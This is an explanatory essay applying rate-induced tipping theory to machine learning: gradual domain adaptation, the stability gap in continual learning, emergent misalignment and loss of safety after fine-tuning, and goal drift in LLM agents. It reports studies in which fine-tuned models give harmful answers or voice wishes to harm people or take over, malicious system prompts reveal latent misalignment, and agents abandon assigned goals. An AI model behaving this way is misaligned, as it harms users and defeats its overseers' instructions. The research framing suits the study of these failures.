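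In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, and the target data were digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. In another, a network learned to classify the gender of high school seniors in photographs from 1905 to 1935, and the target data were photographs from 1969 to 1973. The third used artificial data from two drifting clouds of points. The table gives the accuracy on the target data.

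| Method | Rotated digits | Photographs | Drifting clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% | 47.7% |
| Self-training on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% | 92.5% |
| Self-training in stages | 87.9% | 83.8% | 98.8% |

For the digits, most of the benefit comes from the order of the data. The third method used the same intermediate angles as the staged method but pooled them, and it reached only 38%. For the artificial clouds, pooling already gives most of the benefit, so the order matters much less. The photographs fall in between, though there the method that went directly to the target also had fewer unlabelled images.

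Self-training can fail in this way because a classifier's mistakes can confirm themselves. Kumar and colleagues analyse two round clouds of points centred at $+m$ and $-m$, one for each class. The classifier is a direction $w$, and it assigns a point to the first class if the point lies on the side $w$ points to. The best direction is along $m$. However, the loss that self-training reduces,

$$U(w) = \mathbb E\left[\phi(|w\cdot X|)\right] ,$$

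contains no true labels. Here $X$ is a data point and $\phi$ is a function that falls as the classifier becomes more confident. Because of the absolute value, the opposite direction, $-w$, has exactly the same loss. So there are two equally stable states, one with nearly all labels right and one with nearly all of them wrong. For directions of fixed length, the threshold is at a right angle to $m$.

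If the clouds swap places by turning 180 degrees and both classes are equally common, the unlabelled data at the end are identical to those at the start. Retraining the classifier directly on the final data therefore leaves it unchanged, and it gets almost every label wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the classifier ends at the correct direction if $m$ moves by no more than a quarter of its minimum length at each stage. Thirteen such stages are enough for the full turn. If every retraining ran to completion, three stages of 60 degrees would be enough, because each one would leave the classifier on the right side of the threshold.

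The two-cloud model meets the definition of rate-induced tipping if you measure time in retrainings. The data follow the same path to the same end point, a correct stable state exists throughout, and the outcome depends on how far the data move per retraining. This rate differs from the ratio $r/\eta$ above because Kumar and colleagues assume that the classifier finds the nearby minimum at every stage, so the speed of learning within a stage plays no role.

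The digit experiment fits the definition less completely. The classifier that jumped straight to the target data didn't recover after repeated self-training on it, which suggests that it was in the wrong basin. But the experiment compares only one gradual path with one jump, so it doesn't identify a critical stage size. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) also predicts that large shifts between stages make the labels the classifier generates less accurate, which worsens the final result.

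A control experiment shows that changing the data slowly isn't enough. Instead of turning the digits, Kumar and colleagues replaced upright digits with strongly rotated ones over 20 stages, 5% more each time. The final accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for the direct jump. Each digit was either nearly upright or turned by more than 50 degrees, with no angles in between. The classifier may well have tracked a stable state throughout, but one in which it mislabels the rotated digits. The end points were the same as before, so whether slow change helps depends on the path between them.

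Using more and smaller stages doesn't always help either. In a more general setting, Kumar and colleagues find that the bound on the loss grows at each stage by a factor of

$$\frac{2}{1 - \rho R} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest distance any point moves and $1/R$ is the margin that the classifier tries to keep between the data and its decision boundary. Even for tiny shifts, this factor is about 2. They also construct data on which the loss really does grow exponentially with the number of stages. In rate-induced tipping, by contrast, a slow enough change is always safe if the recovery rate stays above some minimum.

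That condition can fail in self-training. A classifier that trains on its own predicted probabilities, instead of on definite labels, already fits them perfectly, so training doesn't change it. Every classifier is then a resting point, and none attracts its neighbours. In separate runs on the rotated digits, the staged method reached 83.8% accuracy with definite labels but 44.1% with probabilities. Turning off regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its own labels too easily, lowered accuracy to 45.8%.

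### The stability gap

In *continual learning*, a network learns a series of tasks and should keep its skill at the old ones. A common method is *experience replay*, which stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them with the new data. Researchers usually tested such networks only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested them after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a switch to a new task and then recovers, at least partly. They named this temporary drop the *stability gap*.

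In one experiment, a network learned three sets of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. When the rotation between sets increased from 10 to 80 degrees, the final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points. But the lowest accuracy on each earlier set, averaged over those sets, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. In a harder test with 20 tasks of five image classes each, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, while the average lowest accuracy on old tasks was 0.5%. Testing only every 1,000 steps would have put that average lowest accuracy at 3.6%.

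De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance between gradients. When the task switches, the network has already learned the stored examples, so their gradient is close to zero. The new task has a large gradient, which at first determines almost all of the change in the weights. As performance on the old examples worsens, their gradient grows and the network relearns them. Methods that penalise changes to the weights or outputs have the same problem, because the penalty is zero until the weights or outputs have changed.

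An excursion like this can occur without any threshold, even though it looks like the compost bomb, where the soil also makes a large excursion and returns. For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $z$, which both start at 0. The old task requires them to be equal and has the loss $\frac12(x-z)^2$. The new task requires $x = 1$ and has the loss $5(x-1)^2$. Training then reduces the sum of the two losses at a learning rate of 1. The first weight moves quickly towards 1, and the second follows slowly because only the old task acts on it. The difference between them peaks at 0.72 and then shrinks to zero as both settle at 1.

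The combined loss in this example has a single minimum and no threshold. If the new task's target moves gradually from 0 to 1 at speed $v$, the difference never exceeds $v$ and shrinks in proportion to it, with no critical rate. In reversible tipping through a quasithreshold, by contrast, the excursion grows very steeply within a narrow range of rates.

We can't tell these two cases apart from the experiments so far, because De Lange and colleagues varied how different the tasks were but always switched between them suddenly. To distinguish them, someone would have to turn the digits by the same 80 degrees at many different speeds and see whether the lowest accuracy changes gradually or falls steeply near a particular speed. De Lange and colleagues also point out a practical risk that exists in either case, which is that somebody who controls the data could use sudden changes to make a network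 fail temporarily.

Later work makes it harder to attribute the gap to changing data alone. *Chunking* (2023) trained networks on data from a single unchanging distribution, one chunk at a time, and accuracy still dropped at the start of new chunks in all but one of the plots. As in the Atlantic box model, the classification depends on what you count as the external input. The distribution stayed fixed, but the set of examples in use changed with each new chunk, which moved the minimum of the loss.

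Better memory of the old tasks doesn't remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a severe drop in performance even when the training objective is an ideal approximation to the loss on old and new tasks together. The route to the new minimum therefore matters, as well as its position. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, find the same pattern in systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, followed by partial or complete recovery.

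Partial recovery doesn't by itself show irreversible tipping, because the best compromise between two tasks may be worse at the old one than the original weights were. To show tipping, you would have to find that a slower switch to the same final mixture of data leads to a different, better minimum.

### Steps, noise and flat directions

Real training moves in discrete steps, which limits how much a higher learning rate can help. In the discrete version of the one-variable model, the critical drift is still $\eta\mu$ per step. But even with fixed data, the minimum is stable only if $\eta$ is below $1/\sqrt\mu$, because larger steps overshoot it. So no learning rate below this limit can track a minimum that moves by more than $\sqrt\mu$ per step, which is half the distance from the minimum to the threshold.

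Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2026), in *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities*, prove a discrete-time version of the lag formula. If each update multiplies the distance to the current solution by at most $C < 1$, and the solution then moves by $v$ per step, the typical lag is at most $v/(1-C)$ in the long run. They also examine gradient descent with a fixed step size on losses that repeat in a cycle. Depending on the step size, the estimate may converge, cycle, behave chaotically or diverge. Chaos can occur even if all the losses share the same minimum, so an estimate that never settles is not necessarily lagging behind a moving solution.

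Many training methods also use *momentum*, so each step depends partly on earlier ones, and the state includes this memory as well as the weights. *On the stability of gradient descent with second order dynamics* (Gibson, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) proves that such methods remain stable on certain changing losses. But it assumes that the losses are convex, so the weights have no second, separate minimum to fall into.

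Training is noisy too, because each step uses a small random sample of the data. A higher learning rate makes the weights respond faster but also amplifies this noise. In the one-variable model with weak noise of constant strength, the chance of escape depends mainly on

$$\frac{(\mu - r/\eta)^{3/2}}{\eta} .$$

Escapes become rarer as this quantity increases. It is largest at $\eta = 2.5\,r/\mu$, so the safest learning rate is two and a half times the lowest one that could track the changing loss if there were no noise. Above that value, raising the learning rate makes escapes more common, because the extra noise outweighs the benefit of a faster response.

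A network with many weights recovers from a displacement at different rates in different directions. The rate in each direction is the learning rate times the curvature of the loss. The learning rate must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the steepest direction, so recovery in the flattest directions is very slow. If the curvature differs by a factor of 10,000, the weights recover at most 0.02% of a displacement per step in the flattest direction. A change in the data that seems slow over a few hundred steps can therefore be very fast compared with recovery in some directions. Comparing the old weights with the new basins also no longer guarantees tracking when there are several variables, as the Lorenz system and the two-variable example showed.

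The correspondence is weakest where minima are not isolated points. Ding and colleagues assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction around each minimum, which keeps the minima separate. In large networks, many choices of weights can fit the same data equally well, and the minima can form connected sets. Along such a set, the recovery rate is zero, so the slow-change guarantee for a single resting point doesn't apply.

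The two-weight example has such a set, because every point with $x = z$ is a minimum for the old task alone. If you add the new task for a while and then remove it, both weights stay near 1 instead of returning to 0. The weights have moved permanently without crossing a threshold, and adding the new task more slowly wouldn't prevent this. In a real network, different points in a connected set could agree on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. A lasting change of behaviour after a change of data is therefore not enough to establish tipping. You would also need to show that the same change of data, made more slowly, leaves the original behaviour intact.

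## Fine-tuned language models: speed of change against amount of change

Developers adapt a finished language model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The new examples usually replace the earlier training data all at once. The model may then lose a behaviour that its developers wanted to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests, because the switch was too sudden. In that case, a slower switch to the same data would have preserved the behaviour. But the model may instead lose the behaviour because it trained for too long on data that don't support it, and then a slower switch would only have postponed the loss.

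### Learning rate, steps, distance and abruptness

To tell these explanations apart, you have to separate four quantities: the learning rate $\eta$, the number of training steps $n$, the distance, and the abruptness. The *distance* is how far the weights end up from where they started. The *abruptness* depends on the number of steps $N$ over which the data change from the old mixture to the new one.

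If the data are fixed and the steps are small, the weights follow a fixed path downhill. How far along it they get depends only on the product

$$t = \eta n ,$$

which you can think of as training time. Halving the learning rate for the same number of steps therefore stops the weights earlier on the same path. Many training methods rescale the gradient before each step, but the step is still proportional to the learning rate.

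When the data change gradually over $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the change takes a training time of $\eta N$, so its speed relative to learning is proportional to $1/(\eta N)$. This is the ratio $r/\eta$ that determined whether the system tracked or tipped under a drifting loss. For a sudden switch, $N$ is zero, so the relative speed is infinite at every learning rate.

| Change to the training run | Training time | Speed of the data relative to learning |
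|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate, same steps | halves | doubles |
| Halve the learning rate, double all steps | same | same |
| Stop earlier, after the data have settled | falls | same |
| Spread the data change over twice the steps, same total | same | halves |

Only the last of these changes isolates speed. The table leaves out distance because it is a result of training, not a setting. Distance is also an incomplete measure of damage, since a short move in one direction can change a model's behaviour more than a long move in another.

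### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It looks like a good candidate for tipping, because a narrow change in the training data produced a broad change in behaviour.

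Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained each open model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and measured the difference in behaviour. This excludes the damage that any fine-tuning can do. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do to somebody who had betrayed their trust. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

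GPT-4o showed the effect again. On the original study's eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. But of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed a significant effect in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others showed it in only one run.

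Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the open models at intermediate points in a run of about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8, and up to then its alignment score was not significantly worse than that of the version trained on secure code. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping at the last safe point kept 93% of the task performance on average, but only 75% and 87% in two of them.

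"Safe" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, so a small effect could already be present. Some models that looked safe became misaligned easily when given a malicious system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version and about twice as often as the version trained on secure code. Training had apparently already moved the weights some way before the ordinary test detected a change in behavior.

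The data stayed the same throughout each of these runs, and the misalignment appeared as training continued. This suggests that the amount of training was a cause. It doesn't rule out rate-induced tipping, because every run began with a sudden switch to the new data and no run switched more slowly for comparison.

### Why a lower learning rate helped

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate versions of a model, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't stop GPT-4o early in the same way. Instead, they lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default. The gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

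Training at 3% of the default learning rate for the same number of steps is roughly equivalent to stopping the default run after 3% of its steps. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the lower rate to keep training short of the late phase in which the open models became misaligned. This result therefore doesn't establish that there is a critical learning rate between 3% and 100% of the default. To test for an effect of the rate itself, they would have had to train for about 33 times as many steps at the lower rate.

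A lower learning rate protected the old behaviour in GPT-4o, as we would expect if the loss depends on the amount of training. Rate-induced tipping would predict the opposite when the data change gradually, because a model that learns more slowly has more trouble tracking the change.

The learning rate could also affect where training ends, not just how far it gets. In two of the open-model runs, the model became less truthful before it had learned much of the coding task, so stopping early could not produce a model that had learned the task and stayed truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that slower training might lead such a model to a narrower solution, one that produces bad code without changing other behaviour, but they didn't test this.

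Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They note that comparisons between datasets often overlook the learning rate. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and varied the learning rate schedule over about 300 steps. Warm-up lasted 5, 30 or 80 steps. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

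Runs that have learned different amounts shouldn't be compared directly, so Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large advantage in alignment score would suggest that the better run had reached a different minimum. The largest advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but it fell to between 1.5 and about 4 points with 200 to 320 questions. Runs that had learned the risky advice better were generally more misaligned.

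These results support the view that the amount of training is the main influence, at least for this model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. But the experiment could not have found a critical speed of data change, because all the runs received the new data at once. Mixing in some of the old data changes the path the weights take, and a warm-up changes how fast they travel along it.

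### A learning rate that really is critical

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) report a critical learning rate and predict its value. They trained small language models to complete ten sentences with a particular word instead of a near-synonym, for example "longing" instead of "yearning". If the learning rate was too low, the intended word became more probable but never overtook the near-synonym within the ten passes through the data.

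They measured the lowest successful learning rate in several models, then predicted it to within 2.1% for a model they had not used, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. They adjusted the rate for the similarity between the competing words, but this adjustment cancels out when you convert the result back to a plain learning rate. The prediction then amounts to the usual rate of 0.0001 divided by 1.70, or about 0.000059, compared with a measured value of about 0.000060.

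The number 1.70 is the average of 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83, the values for three models with similar geometry. If Prakash and Dontabhaktuni had used one of these values instead, the prediction would have been 85% too high, 22% too high or 41% too low, respectively. A single close prediction from such scattered values is weak evidence of a general law. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni say that the results shouldn't be extrapolated to ordinary fine-tuning without new measurements.

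This critical rate doesn't mark a loss of tracking. The data don't change during training, so there is no moving stable state to follow. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni give an approximate condition for the intended word to win,

$$\eta\,n\,(1 - G) \gtrsim 1 ,$$

where $G$ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two words are. The learning rate and the number of steps appear only as a product. With twice as many steps, half the learning rate should be enough. Below the critical rate, the model has simply not trained enough to change its answer.

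Their work also explains why a sudden change in behaviour is poor evidence of tipping. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities with a function called the *softmax*. For two competing words whose scores differ by $\zeta$, the probability of the first word is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\zeta}} .$$

As $\zeta$ rises steadily from $-2$ to 2, this probability rises from 12% to 88%. If the model always picks the more probable word, its answer changes at a single moment. This jump can happen without the weights crossing a threshold between basins. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni call such jumps "phantom" transitions and found them even in models whose word representations they had frozen.

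In their most dramatic example, they report that a change of 0.009 in the score gap coincided with a jump of 0.69 in their measure of success. If the softmax used the gap on that scale, the ratio between the two probabilities would have changed by only about 1%, too little to explain the jump on its own. Either the gap is on a different scale or something else contributed.

### The geometry of gradual damage

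The amount of training can produce a seemingly sudden loss of safety in another way. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in a space of billions of weights, because a random change would almost entirely miss them.

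Their explanation is that the path curves. Suppose that the first fine-tuning step is at right angles to the sensitive directions. As the weights move, the gradient changes, and the later steps can have a component in those directions. For a short training time $t$, the displacement is

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g ,$$

where $g$ is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes with the weights. The first term does no damage because it misses the sensitive directions. The second term does damage if it points partly along them.

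Let $\gamma$ be the strength of this sideways pull, in units in which the damage is half the square of the displacement. The displacement in the sensitive directions is then about $\gamma t^2/2$, and the damage about

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8} .$$

Damage that grows with the fourth power of training time increases smoothly, but it can easily look like a threshold because most of it comes late. It reaches only 6% of its final value at half the training time and 41% at 80%. The formula does not include how fast the data change. Halving the learning rate for a fixed number of steps would cut the damage to a sixteenth, but doubling the steps would restore it.

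The law applies only near the start of training. The paper's main experiments test whether datasets that move the weights further in the sensitive directions do more damage, but they don't test the fourth power. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems, the score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in one model but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in the other.

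When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, movement in sensitive directions separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. The separation was not clear under *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA for their open models, and Zhang and colleagues used it for all of theirs. The geometric account may still apply to those experiments, but the evidence for it is weakest there.

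### Is the old behaviour stable under the new data?

A loss of behaviour is rate-induced only if some weights that produce the old behaviour lie near a minimum of the *new* training loss. The original model's good behaviour before fine-tuning doesn't show that such weights exist.

In the theory of Springer and colleagues, nothing in the fine-tuning loss pulls the weights back towards the old behaviour. They assume that the original model is the best one for the alignment skills, but the new task's loss slopes away from that starting point. A model can then lose its old behaviour however quickly or slowly the data change, so this is not rate-induced tipping.

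New data may also directly oppose the old behaviour. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their general test. On average, the last safe point came after only 39% of the reduction in training loss, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This is unsurprising because some of the test concerned people's safety, which the training examples taught the models to disregard. Introducing the same advice more slowly would not remove that conflict.

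The old behaviour has a better chance of remaining stable if the final data still include examples of it. Let $\lambda$ be the share of new data in the mixture, so that the loss is

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) .$$

If the old loss has an isolated minimum with curvature $H$ in all directions, a small share of new data moves that minimum by approximately

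$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,H^{-1}g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the new loss at the old minimum. This is a moving stable state. It moves furthest in the directions where the old loss curves least, because the old examples resist movement there only weakly. The formula says nothing about whether the minimum survives up to the final value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the old examples no longer contribute anything.

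When a model is fine-tuned on bad data from one domain, the training loss may have two kinds of minimum. A narrow solution would give bad answers only in that domain, while a general solution would give them everywhere. Soligo and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that the general solution is much easier to reach and more stable. A slow enough change might still lead the model to the narrow solution if that solution is a stable state. If it is only a point on a slope towards the general solution, the model will leave it after enough training.

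Signs of the old behaviour inside a model also don't prove that the old stable state still exists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning preserves a model's internal representation of safety but disrupts its connection to the answer. The representation may survive only because training didn't act on it, and there may be nothing that would restore it after a disturbance. Refusals require both the representation and a working connection, so the two together would have to be stable for the old state to still exist.

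Another possible sign of separate stable states is that a model's behaviour still depends on its earlier training when the current data are the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. After training on risky advice, the model seemed to recover within 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. This could have meant that the safe data had moved the model into a basin that was harder to leave.

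The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. They also found no consistent link between sudden changes in the direction of training and the onset of misalignment. The study covers one model and only abrupt switches, so it doesn't rule out separate stable states. But it shows that an incidental difference between datasets can look like a lasting effect of a model's history.

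### A test of gradual against abrupt fine-tuning

None of these experiments introduces the same data at different speeds and then compares the models after equal training. A direct test could use risky financial advice, since fine-tuning on it misaligned both the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Testing models of that size would take much less compute than a test that needs a model with more than 200 billion parameters.

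The final mixture should contain enough risky advice to misalign the model after a sudden switch, but also enough ordinary conversations with good answers that the old behaviour might remain stable. The existing results don't establish the right share of risky advice, so the researchers would have to try several.

Before testing different speeds, researchers could check whether a model trained on the final mixture can remain either aligned or misaligned. They would misalign a copy of the model by training it on risky advice alone, then train it for a long time on the final mixture. If it returns to good behaviour, the misaligned state isn't stable under that mixture, and a fast change can't trap the model there permanently. If it stays misaligned, they would next test whether the original model can stay aligned under the same mixture.

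For the gradual run, the share of risky advice would rise linearly from zero to its final value over $N$ steps and then stay there for $M$ steps. The abrupt run would spend its first $N/2$ steps on ordinary conversations alone and the remaining $N/2 + M$ steps on the final mixture. If the final share is $\lambda_f$, the effective number of steps on risky advice is the same in both runs:

$$\tfrac12\lambda_fN + \lambda_fM = \lambda_f\left(\tfrac N2 + M\right) .$$

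Both runs therefore use the same examples, number of steps and final mixture, and differ only in the order of the data. The learning rate should stay constant, because lowering it during the run would also change how quickly the weights can adjust to the changing mixture.

To choose $N$, the researchers could disturb the weights slightly and measure how long the old behaviour takes to recover. In the one-variable model, a smooth shift of twice the gap between the stable state and the threshold is safe if its middle four-fifths takes at least about 4.4 recovery times. If a language model recovered in 50 steps, that would suggest a change lasting several hundred steps. But a large network's weights recover far more slowly in some directions, so the test should cover a wide range of speeds, including some much slower runs.

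The slowest run is the crucial control, as it was for the Atlantic circulation. It should continue for a long time at the final mixture, to check that the model's old behaviour isn't just slow to fade. The researchers should compare the runs at equal training loss, then keep training them to see whether any difference lasts.

| Slow run | Abrupt run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the old behaviour | loses it permanently | irreversible rate-induced tipping |
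| keeps the old behaviour | loses it, then recovers | reversible tipping or a stability gap |
| loses the old behaviour | loses it | behaviour not stable, or slow run still too fast |
| keeps the old behaviour | keeps it | tracking at these two speeds |

A fine-tuned model that tracks its stable state at the slowest and fastest speeds of change could still tip at speeds in between. Kiers and Jones found this pattern in their two-variable system.

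Gradually raising the share of risky advice is also only one possible path, and Kumar and colleagues' digit experiments showed that the path can determine the outcome. Another path, equivalent to turning the digits gradually, would be to make the advice itself riskier by degrees. If that preserved the old behaviour when changing the proportions did not, the path would matter in fine-tuning too.

Each speed needs many runs with different random seeds, because some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with one seed but not the other. Each speed also needs several hundred test questions, because Zhang and colleagues saw large chance differences with 24. The good and bad answers should have similar lengths. Some tests should use malicious system prompts, which can reveal changes that ordinary questions miss.

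Even a lasting difference between the slow and abrupt runs could arise without a threshold if many sets of weights fit the final data equally well and the order of the data determines which of them training reaches. Comparing runs across the range of speeds helps distinguish this from tipping. Without a threshold, the final behaviour would probably change gradually with $N$, whereas tipping would make the share of misaligned runs rise steeply around a particular speed. The researchers could also disturb the weights of the models that kept the old behaviour, then train them further on the final mixture. This would restore the old behaviour if it were a stable state, but not if the weights lay in a flat set of minima.

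Finally, they could repeat the gradual runs at half the learning rate, keeping $N$ the same and doubling the number of steps after the data stop changing. Total training time, measured as learning rate times steps, would be no longer than before. If lag is the cause, more of these runs should still lose the old behaviour, which an explanation based on the amount of training would not predict.

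## Deployed models and agents: what could fail to keep up

Developers usually leave a language model's weights fixed once they deploy it, but users keep asking about new things and companies keep adding tools and instructions. Rapid changes like these can cause rate-induced tipping only if some part of the system also changes over time and lags behind them.

A model with fixed weights and no memory contains nothing that could lag, because its answer depends only on the text it receives in that call, plus some randomness. Suppose a company's customers switch from English to Welsh. The thousandth Welsh question gets the same kind of answer whether the switch took a day or a year. If the Welsh answers are worse, the cause is how the model generalizes from its training data, and a slower switch wouldn't have helped. The people who supervise the model could still lag, since they might need time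 to notice the problem.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model a state it otherwise lacked, a running record of emotional tone that software stores outside the model and describes in each prompt. The model was tested in a 25-turn conversation that turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Without the record, the measure of path dependence is zero by construction. It was 4.4 with a record that copied the previous turn's tone, and the tone recovered in all five runs. With strong momentum added to the record, the measure rose to 21.2 and the tone recovered in none of the five runs.

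This follows from the update rule, which multiplies a disturbance by $\sqrt\mu$ each turn, where $\mu$ is the momentum coefficient. At the highest setting, $\mu = 0.95$, a disturbance takes about 39 turns to fall to roughly a third of its size, which is longer than the whole conversation. The record therefore lags badly, but the rule has only one resting point for any steady tone, so there is no threshold. The record would recover in a longer conversation unless the model's own replies kept the tone negative.

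*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) varies the speed of change by comparing agents with and without such a state when patients deteriorate suddenly or slowly. But the state is a level of concern, not a goal, and the language model only turns it into text.

### The context as a state

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools. At each step, software gives it a *context*, which contains its instructions, the messages so far and its own earlier actions. The weights stay fixed while the context grows, and old parts of the context can still influence behaviour after the situation has changed. The moving stable state would be the behaviour the agent would settle into if its instructions and circumstances stayed as they are now. A threshold would separate contexts that lead the agent back to that behaviour from contexts that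 lead it to different behaviour.

In a rough model of the lag, behaviour depends on the average of everything in the context. If the context holds $n$ steps, one more step closes only $1/(n+1)$ of the gap between the old average and the new material. This works like a learning rate that falls as the context grows, so an agent with a long history would adapt more slowly. After 16 steps of old behaviour, ten new steps make up 38% of the context, but after 32 steps, only 24%.

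Real models don't give every part of a conversation equal weight, and how much the earlier parts matter seems to depend on the behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports how closely three models' internal activity matched their usual assistant character in conversations of up to 15 turns. The match weakened in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the match, but only 10% of the variation in how much the match had changed since the previous reply. The character therefore seems to follow the user with little lag. This isn't conclusive, because each message also depends on the conversation so far. A cleaner test would send the same message after different conversations.

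Actions seem to persist for longer. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) found that the quality of an agent's first four steps affected its performance over the next 60, even after those four had dropped out of the context. Models tend to imitate their own earlier actions, so they can keep repeating a pattern after the original steps are gone. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier states have less influence when a conversation's topics are inconsistent. An abrupt change of subject might therefore break a habit that a gradual one would preserve, the opposite of what rate-induced tipping would predict.

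Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tried to measure a resting point. They defined drift, $D$, as the difference between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. In one task, the model had to write three formal bullet points while the user increasingly pushed for a casual style. Drift fluctuated around a level specific to each model instead of growing without limit. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

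$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t .$$

If $b$ is negative, drift tends to return to $-a/b$. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this level was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 with reminders of the goal.

A negative slope is weak evidence of a pull towards a resting point, because pure noise also produces a negative slope. If $D$ varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of its previous values, a lower value would usually follow a high one and the fitted slope would be about $-1$. The fitted line also crosses zero only once, so this method can't find a threshold even if one exists.

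### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured whether language model agents keep to a goal under pressure. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set a goal, such as maximizing profit, while news articles and emails argued for a competing one, such as cutting carbon emissions. The messages never directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score runs from 0, meaning the agent invests as it does without pressure, to 1.

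After 30 steps with a simple prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt telling them to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, agents pursued profit until the fund reached a set size, then had to switch immediately to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents generally failed to sell old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones. The portfolio is also part of the state, because holdings remain until the agent sells them.

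Arike and colleagues also tested why longer first phases cause more drift. Replacing the first phase with filler text of the same length usually caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions isn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. They consider this suggestive evidence that agents imitate patterns in their context, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

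In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models all stayed close to zero drift, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

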